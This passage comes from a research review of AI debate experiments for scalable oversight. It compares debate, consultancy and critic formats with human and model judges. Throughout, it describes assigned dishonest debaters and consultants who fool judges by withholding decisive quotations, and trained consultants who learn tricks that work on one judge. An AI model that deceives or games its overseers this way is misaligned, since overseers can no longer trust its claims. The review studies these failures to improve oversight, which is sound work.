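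Judges did better in human debates than in consultancies, even though they saw less of the story (3.5% on average, against 5.8%). The amount of evidence seems to have mattered less than who chose it. Consultants defending the wrong answer could quote at length and leave out the passage that settled the question, and they fooled the judge 40% of the time.

#### Why judges got answers wrong

The researchers read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and noted what had gone wrong, often finding more than one problem. The table gives the most common problems as shares of the wrong verdicts in each format. Each format had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

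| Problem | Debate | Consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Debaters didn't answer each other | 21% | 0% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 52% |

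Some of the debate errors look easy to fix. In another 8% of the wrong debates, the judge stopped right after changing sides, before the debaters could answer the new reasoning. A rule requiring one more round in these cases, and when the judge stops after the first round, would address a third of the errors. The researchers also expect more skilled debaters to leave out less evidence. But more skill would also help the dishonest side, and they acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have worked.

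Judges could ask questions in both debates and consultancies, so the experiment doesn't show how much judge questioning contributed. In consultancies, some judges got a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage through careful questioning, but in half of the failures they couldn't. They had to guess what the consultant was hiding, whereas in a debate the opponent had read the story and could quote the passage.

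#### Why GPT-4 did no better in debate

GPT-4 was a weak debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. Judges scored it 1.6 out of 5 for responding to its opponent, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters.

GPT-4 was a poor liar as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. The researchers suggest that judges could tell which side it was on when they caught it in a clumsy lie, while an honest GPT-4 never gave them such a clear signal. Debate is supposed to protect judges from persuasive liars, which the GPT-4 consultant rarely was. Later model debaters did better, and debate also helped the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

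One weakness of the human comparison is that the researchers didn't randomly assign sessions to debate or consultancy from the start. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't introduce consultancy until June, and the mix of participants changed in between. They used partial controls to check for this.

### Which change made the difference

Debate helped human judges in the 2023 experiments but not in the 2022 ones. The two kinds of experiment took their questions from the same source but differed in almost everything else.

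| | One-turn study | Two-turn study | Human debates of 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to five minutes | Quotations only |
| Replies | None | One rebuttal to each argument | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
| Judge questioning | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly university debaters |
| Baseline | Both sides' quotations, no arguments | Both sides' quotations, no arguments | One advisor, wrong half the time |

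Nobody has changed these differences one at a time, but the baseline probably explains much of the disagreement. Judges in the comparison group saw evidence for both answers in the 2022 studies, but only what one side chose to show them in the 2023 consultancies. If the 2023 researchers had also tested judges who saw both sides' quotations without any arguments, those judges might have beaten the 74% from consultancy too. The results are therefore compatible, since judges may benefit from seeing evidence picked by both sides but gain little from the arguments around it.

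The GPT-4 sessions come closest to a controlled test of debater skill, because only the debaters changed. Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared with GPT-4, which suggests that skill matters. But accuracy rose by six points in consultancy and fell by six in debate, and neither change was statistically significant on its own. Better debaters may have widened the gap as much by lowering accuracy in consultancy as by raising it in debate.

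### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject that judges already had opinions about, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, and recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics as judges. Two copies of GPT-4o, given relevant sources to cite, debated each claim over three rounds, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. The judge could question either copy in each round. The baseline was again assigned consultancy, and the study collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

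| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Overall, judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the advantage for sceptics wasn't statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, and the groups differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

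In the consultancy sessions, a single advisor could easily lead people to the right or wrong answer. Judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the consultant argued against it.

Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, where lower is better and confident mistakes are penalised most heavily. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges who had heard from a consultant would have scored better by doing that.

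Sceptics began almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so their general views on COVID-19 had little effect on how they judged these particular claims. This makes the study a milder test of prejudice than it might seem. The same 68 people also provided all 896 sessions, so the sample is smaller than the number of sessions suggests. Carro and colleagues add that judging one debate can affect how people judge the next.

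### Judges who know what the model thinks

In these experiments, judges couldn't tell from the side a model argued which answer it would have chosen itself. A real supervisor will often know or be able to guess the model's choice, and may be inclined to trust it. Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy to put people in this position.

Each of the 192 people in their first study answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers finished with 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the rest, but their improvement from their starting accuracy wasn't significantly larger. Reading both arguments made people less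 willing to move towards the model's answer.

Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that lied without contradicting itself, so this success may not carry over to more capable systems.

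The second study was meant to attract more committed participants and give them more time. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone read the model's answer first, and half also received a list of things to check, written by the same model. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Specialists thought that only about 40% of the suggested checks would help a non-expert, so the list may just have been poor.

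Another ten people did the research without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that the model's answers added little to what people could find on their own. People in a later group were offered $15 for each right answer, but they still grew more confident in the model's wrong answers as they researched.

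Neither study included opponents who replied to each other, so they don't show what a full debate would do.

### The same debates before people and models

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use language models instead. Carro and colleagues tested both on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific developments, such as exascale computing and lab-grown embryo models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers used simultaneous turns because one of their earlier experiments suggested that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

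Each false statement fitted a broader false belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft will probably also accept that the United States only did exploratory research on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. In fact, it banned such flights. About half the human judges started with the broader false belief. Each judged only one session and agreed not to look anything up.

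| What people saw | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 people | 11 people |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people |

The best evidence for debate is that it corrected 19 judges and misled only 4. Most of the improvement came from judges with the wrong broader belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Consultancy misled about as many judges as it corrected, but it raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73%.

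The comparison with consultancy is less secure. The debate judges happened to start ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. They finished nine points higher, but with groups this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in four. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above guessing. Judges in this experiment had no source for the facts except the debaters, whereas judges in the 2023 story debates could rely on quotations that software had checked.

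#### Several human judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. They sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Both gains were statistically significant and larger than for single judges. In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it online in small groups. Individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, so discussion didn't improve accuracy, and the majority vote was no more accurate than the individuals. Weighting votes by confidence looks more promising, but the difference is small.

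#### Model judges

The model judges received no hidden information and started with far more knowledge than the people had.

| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

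Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The paper's title, which says that weaker AI models don't correct their judgements through debate, is too sweeping because one of them did. Most of these models already knew the facts, so they had few judgements to correct. Gemma had more to learn but seems to have been easy to mislead.

To make the models more like people, Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold the true or the false broader belief. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief was right 13.1% of the time before debate and 8.1% after it, whereas people with false beliefs improved by 24 points. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model was harder to persuade, because it may just have been following its instructions to answer from an assigned point of view. But the instructions also told it to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough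 reasons. Other models reacted differently to the same instructions, and the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

Panels of models gained little from debate. The majority-vote accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5% to 53.8%, which wasn't significant, and panels of seven did no better. Making three copies discuss the debate until they agreed lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When only one judge had the right answer, it tended to switch to the answer of the other two. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the researchers had also given these judges different personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the gain.

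#### Using models in place of people

A model judge that gains nothing from a debate may have been able to answer correctly without it, so its result is weak evidence about a person who couldn't. Giving the model a human profile doesn't reliably solve this. Rahman and colleagues gave model judges the backgrounds and beliefs of human participants, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues' role-playing models mostly finished closer to human accuracy, but often without the improvement that people showed. Experiments with model judges could therefore make debate look more or less effective than it is for people, depending on the model's prior knowledge and how consistently it plays its role.

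This matters less if the developer intends to use a model as the judge, because the model's performance is then the relevant measure. If people will judge the debates, researchers would need to test at least a sample of the same debates on people, and compare how often human and model judges are right at the end and how often they change a wrong answer to a right one.

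## Experiments with model judges and untrained debaters

Most experiments since 2024 have used model judges. Researchers usually prompt ordinary chat models to debate without training them to win. These experiments show how much the rules help when the debaters have not practiced exploiting them.

### Debates about hidden stories

In 2024, Khan and colleagues used both people and models as judges. Their questions came from the same collection of long stories as the New York University experiments. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, read the story and argued for different answers. For each argument, the researchers drew 16 candidates and used the one a scoring model rated most persuasive, a method called best-of-N sampling. Debaters could write 150 words per round and consultants 300, so the judge read about the same amount in both formats.

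| Judge | Direct answering | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model did no better than guessing without help and scored 92.5% when given the whole story. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between those two scores.

The human results for debate and consultancy come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The 60% for direct answering is less comparable, because people answered a different batch of 24 questions. After a debate, judges were more accurate when they were more confident. When the researchers discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and judges were right on 94% of them. Combining up to six people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate to between 95% and 98%. That is above the OpenAI team's 90% target, but a single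 quotation could often settle these questions.

A small replication had similar results. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the published code on 40 questions for about $60, with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and no best-of-N sampling. The judge was right 40% of the time alone, 82.5% after debate and 85% when given the story. After consultancy it was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 32.5% when it defended the wrong one. These figures average 65%, although Fleming reports 57.5%. With only 40 questions, each percentage could easily be off by ten points. Debate's gain over direct answering is too large to be explained by such an error, but the size of its gain over consultancy is uncertain.

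### What the quotations contributed

Much of debate's advantage on these questions seems to come from the evidence debaters quote. Khan and colleagues ran debates in which GPT-4-Turbo could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The model judge did best with quotations alone, worse with both, and worst with arguments alone. Without checked quotations, the debater defending the wrong answer could make up its own version of the story.

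In the one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, people also did best when they saw quotations without arguments. Of the 16 human judges who answered the 2024 questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. So on a hidden-text task, debate may work mainly by getting two sides to pick out evidence.

### Nine tasks, most with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues added tasks in which the judge could see all the evidence, to test whether debate also helps there. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million model calls. Three of the tasks hid a text from the judge: a story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of the answer to a hard science question. Five text tasks hid nothing and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics, formal logic, and the same science questions without the explanations. The ninth task used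 questions with images, which the judge could also see. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, with best-of-4 sampling in the debates.

Judges were more accurate after debate than after assigned consultancy on every task, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference on the image task was statistically significant. Debate compared much less favourably with direct answering, and the result depended on the judge.

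| Judge | Debate against direct answering, hidden text | Debate against direct answering, full-view text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image task, and debate and direct answering didn't differ significantly on that task. On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it read the text directly.

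Kenton and colleagues set aside two of the full-view results. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself rather than a stronger system. That leaves one judge with a small gain and another with no clear gain. A *p*-value of 0.037 is also weak evidence when an experiment makes this many comparisons. The researchers suggest that chat models have had far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, so training the judges might help.

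#### Correct objections that the judge ignored

The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 about formal logic and 12 about common misconceptions. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the mistake came from the judge's own faulty reasoning. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use this criticism. In six of the 12 debates about misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer.

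Instructing the judge to reason step by step before deciding either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges replaced the debaters' better reasoning with their own. Giving the judge six worked examples also didn't significantly help.

### More persuasive debaters

Training debaters to win should make them more persuasive, which could help the judge or mislead it. Khan and colleagues investigated this without training by making 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models. They varied N in best-of-N sampling, and had some debaters revise their drafts after reading a model's criticism. The debaters then competed before GPT-4-Turbo as judge and received Elo ratings, which work as they do in chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

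1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Averaged over several model judges, GPT-4-Turbo's rating was 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's was −60, both with best-of-16 sampling. The formula therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of debates between the two.

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When a debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate if the debater had a higher rating. In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy fell as N increased, because consultants became more persuasive mainly when they defended wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that training already makes chat models good at arguing for right answers, so they have more room to improve at deception.

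The stronger debaters on this task used longer and more genuine quotations, so their persuasiveness came partly from better evidence. GPT-4-Turbo usually both chose the arguments and judged the debate. When another model chose the arguments, the link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker.

People were also less accurate when they judged debates between weaker models. But their accuracy was similar for Claude 2.1's debates and GPT-3.5-Turbo's, even though model judges' ratings of the two were 139 points apart. Such ratings therefore seem to be only a rough guide to what persuades people.

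The pattern was weaker across the nine tasks. Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters and found that stronger ones made the judge somewhat more accurate on hidden-text tasks, but made little difference on full-view text tasks. All five were more persuasive when defending the right answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with their ratings. Using best-of-4 sampling instead of a single draft seemed to make Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive without significantly changing the judge's accuracy. So the evidence that persuasive debaters help the judge comes mostly from tasks where they can quote a hidden text.

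### When the stronger model chooses its answer

In practice, a model would usually defend an answer it had chosen. Kenton and colleagues studied this in open consultancy and open debate using sessions they had already run. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for its own answer to each question. For open consultancy, they looked only at sessions in which the consultant defended that answer. For open debate, they treated the debater defending that answer as having chosen it, and its opponent as having to disagree.

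The model chose the right answer on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of full-view text questions and 71% of image questions, so a judge who always accepted its choice would have had the same scores.

In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were much better at rejecting wrong choices, but they also rejected more right ones. Judges were therefore more accurate overall in open consultancy on the hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, while weaker judges did worse in open debate.

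Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a model chooses correctly on 84 of 100 questions. After consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of its answers, whether or not they are right. After debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The judge is right on about 77 questions after consultancy and 75 after debate, but it accepts about 14 wrong answers after consultancy and only 8 after debate. If these verdicts were used as rewards in training, consultancy would reinforce more of the model's mistakes.

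When a consultant defended a wrong answer, judges did worse if the consultant had chosen that answer than if the researchers had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard for the judge too.

### A critic that may agree

In open debate, the second debater has to disagree even when the first is right. Elasky and colleagues removed this requirement in experiments published in May 2026. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and either agrees or disagrees. After two rounds of speeches, the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The proposer and critic can both win if they agree. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

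The researchers used two kinds of full-view task: 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle solution counted as correct if it matched the right grid exactly.

#### The score

Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance with macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge that nearly always gives the same verdict. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", F1 combines two shares:

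- *P*, the share of solutions given that verdict that deserve it
- *R*, the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it

F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 74%, but its F1 is 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is about 0.43. The gains below are in points, or hundredths of macro-F1, and aren't directly comparable with accuracy gains from other experiments.

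#### Five pairs of models

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone by proposer's model | Solved alone by judge | Debate's gain over open consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
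| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains were statistically significant and the last two changes weren't. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first gain to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable estimate. The gains on the puzzles are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles, and the true values could plausibly range from about 6 to 25 points. For the last two pairs, the experiment was large enough that a true gain of more than about 3 to 5 points is unlikely.

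On the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower after debate than after consultancy, while the share of right solutions it rejected was about the same. A critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

As a judge, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected many correct solutions when it saw only the solution. Adding the critic's opening statement made it 33 percentage points more likely to accept a correct solution. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, the same addition made little difference to how often it accepted correct solutions but cut its acceptance of wrong ones by 35 percentage points.

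### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps in this setting if two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just reporting that the critic disagrees.

The critic was clearly better than the judge in the three successful pairs. In the other two, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. The critics in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough for a pair to succeed.

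To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers examined samples of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. The three judges that gained from debate did so in at least 88% of the sampled verdicts after both debate and consultancy. For gpt-oss-20B, the share fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. The judges in the 2024 logic debates had similarly failed to use correct objections.

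Five pairs aren't enough to show that both conditions matter. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairs, where the critic had no worthwhile advantage for the judge to use. Testing the second condition would require pairing a good critic with a judge that doesn't check its claims. The pairs also differed in general ability and in the tasks they faced, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations.

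#### A stronger judge or a different prompt

The size of the gain also depended on how well the judge did without a critic. Elasky and colleagues had two judges read the same code debates between Qwen3.5-122B models, and tested each judge with two prompts. The original prompt told the judge to be suspicious of the proposer's defence and to work through an example, while the simpler prompt left out these instructions.

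| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1 after open consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

The last gain wasn't statistically significant. Debate scores hardly changed, while consultancy scores rose with a stronger judge or, in most cases, a simpler prompt. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse at assessing solutions without a critic. However, the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format.

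The table suggests that the critic lets a smaller judge benefit from a larger model's check of the solution. With a critic, the 35B judge did slightly better than the 122B judge did without one. On all three successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have had similar results by accepting the critic's verdict. That would be risky with a critic trained to persuade, and these experiments don't show whether a judge would do as well against one.

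The gain doesn't seem to come just from giving the judge more to read. For the two Qwen pairs, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the first. They call this double consultancy, although here the judge rules on each solution separately instead of choosing between cases for opposing answers. The second consultant didn't significantly help the larger judge, and it lowered the smaller judge's score by 5.6 points.

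#### Mistakes in the answer key

A flawed answer key can make debate look worse than it is. In earlier experiments by the same group on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced much of this to faulty tasks and tests. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last days. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge accepted them, and the test marked them wrong.

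An automated review found possible problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. The researchers left the whole set out of their main experiments. They also left out mathematics problems graded only on the final answer, because a critic could approve a right answer without checking the crucial step behind it.

### Replies and judge questioning

Most of the gain from debate in the 2026 experiments came from the critic's opening statement, although debate is supposed to help because each side can answer the other. On the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer who needs a single verdict could therefore have a model write a solution, have a critic check it once, and give the solution and critique to the judge.

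Extra rounds of debate hadn't helped in the 2024 experiments either. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges did best after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in longer debates, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse. In consultancy, where the judge could ask questions, accuracy rose with more rounds because the judge grew less likely to believe the consultant. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three in debate or consultancy.

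Letting the judge ask questions during a debate didn't make judges more accurate. Human judges in the 2024 story experiment were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. On a larger set of 400 story questions, model judges did worse when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters on the judge's behalf. In the replication by Fleming, the judge got 30 of 40 questions right with questioning and 33 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues also found no significant effect in a preliminary test and left judge questioning out of their main experiments. Nobody in these studies had trained the debaters to answer questions well or the judges to ask useful ones.

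#### Opponents or colleagues

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports a more direct test of whether replies help. The researchers collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model defended its answer for five turns. In double consultancy, each wrote five turns without seeing the other's. In a third format, the researchers told the models to cooperate, look for the main point of disagreement and change their answers if persuaded. Two weaker models acted as judges.

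| Format | Average judge accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Direct answering | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |

Double consultancy beat debate in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge, question set and pair of models. This contradicts the paper's statement that the interactive formats generally did better. Debate did especially badly on the hardest set of questions. So the replies in debate seem to have made these judges' task harder on average.

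The result for cooperation looks better, but it provides little evidence about supervision. The two models ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted the answers they agreed on. A judge who always sided with the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6%. The researchers also assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, while debate is meant to work even if one model tries to mislead the judge.

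### Measured effects of each choice

None of these experiments tested cross-examination of a frozen copy or recursion. Cooperation in the 620-question experiment resembled recursion because the models looked for their main point of disagreement. But they could also change their answers, so the result doesn't show what effect narrowing the dispute had. Kenton and colleagues left debate with cross-examination for future work.

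In the table, "tested once" means that only one of these studies varied the choice, even if it used several models. "Never isolated" means that none of them varied the choice on its own.

| Design choice | Measured effect with untrained model debaters | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More rounds or rebuttals | No gain, and lower accuracy for some weak judges | Tested repeatedly |
| Judge questioning | No gain for people, and no gain or a loss for model judges | Tested repeatedly |
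| More persuasive debaters | Higher accuracy on hidden-text tasks, little change on full-view text tasks | Tested repeatedly |
| Instructions to the judge | Effects differed between models, and one prompt doubled debate's apparent gain | Tested repeatedly |
| Speaking in turn or at the same time | No significant difference in average accuracy | Tested once |
| Checked quotations | Lower accuracy when debaters couldn't use them | Tested once |
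| Replies, compared with two separate cases | Lower average accuracy | Tested once |
| One debater chooses its answer | Judges rejected more wrong answers than in open consultancy, but also more right ones | Tested once |
| Adding a critic to open consultancy | A gain of 7 to 16 macro-F1 points for three pairs of models, none for two | Tested once |
| Letting the critic agree instead of making it object | Unknown | Never isolated |
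| Recursion | Unknown | Never isolated |
| Cross-examination | Unknown | Never isolated |

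## Experiments that train the debaters

The case for debate is about models that have learned, over many games, what persuades the judge. Untrained debaters haven't had this practice, so a rule against a trick may look useless only because they haven't discovered it. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing with untrained models, but left open whether rebuttals help during training.

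Best-of-N sampling only partly imitates training, because it selects from outputs the model already produces occasionally. Training can strengthen behaviour that the original model almost never shows, and a trick that works on one question can spread to others.

### Two experiments with hidden stories

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan describes an early attempt to train debaters, in which two copies of Claude 2 argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The reward for each argument was the judge model's raw score for its answer minus the raw score for the other answer. If the judge scored answer A two points above answer B, the argument for A received 2 and the argument for B received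 −2.

Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the known answers to the training questions. The debaters became more persuasive, and over 50 training steps the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without any arguments stayed at about 67%. The gain came from training the judge, because each figure averages over debaters of different strengths. Radhakrishnan found no clear link between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy.

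Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find a link. They used the same kind of question, with two rounds of simultaneous turns. Their debater was a small open model, Llama 3 8B, which first learned the format by imitating transcripts of earlier debates. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. The ordinary version was overconfident and sided with a consultant 72% of the time, so they first tuned it on verdicts that people gave in two earlier experiments. The judge then stayed fixed while the debaters trained.

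#### How the debaters learned

Training worked as follows:

1. On each of its turns, the model writes two versions of a speech for the same side.
2. Each version continues to the end of the debate, where the judge states its confidence in that side. A version that leads to several endings gets their average as its reward.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write the version with the higher reward.

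This is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Ordinary DPO uses only the fact that one output is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the two speeches earn rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, training aims for a model that prefers the first speech with this probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

If the first speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the second leaves it 50% confident, the target is 80%. If the figures are 51% and 50%, the target is 52%, so training favors the first speech only slightly.

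This training raised the model's estimated win rate against an average opponent, drawn from different stages of training, from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, a clearly significant gain, although the debaters' reward never depended on which answer was right. Training consultants in the same way raised the rate at which the judge sided with them from 36% to about 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

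#### What double consultancy shows about rebuttal

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy. The figures are averages over all stages of training.

| Format | Judge accuracy | What it adds to the format above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned consultancy | 68% | |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | A separate session for the other answer |
| Double consultancy | 75% | Both cases side by side |
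| Debate | 77% | Training against an opponent, and one round of replies |

Double consultancy closes seven points of the nine-point gap between assigned consultancy and debate, even though it contains no replies. The other two points may come from a difference in training, since all three forms of consultancy used a model trained to persuade the judge alone, whereas the debaters had trained against an opponent. The judge was also as accurate after one-round debates, which contain no replies, as after longer ones. Rebuttal therefore seems to have helped the judge little here, even after training, though a model this small may have been bad at it.

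Training against an opponent led the debater to quote almost twice as much of the story as before. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated the first. The researchers then tested both with a different judge, GPT-4o, which they hadn't tuned. Debaters that did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

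Since extra quotations help on any hidden-text task, the four-point gain is weak evidence about full-view tasks.

### Training a model to give better answers

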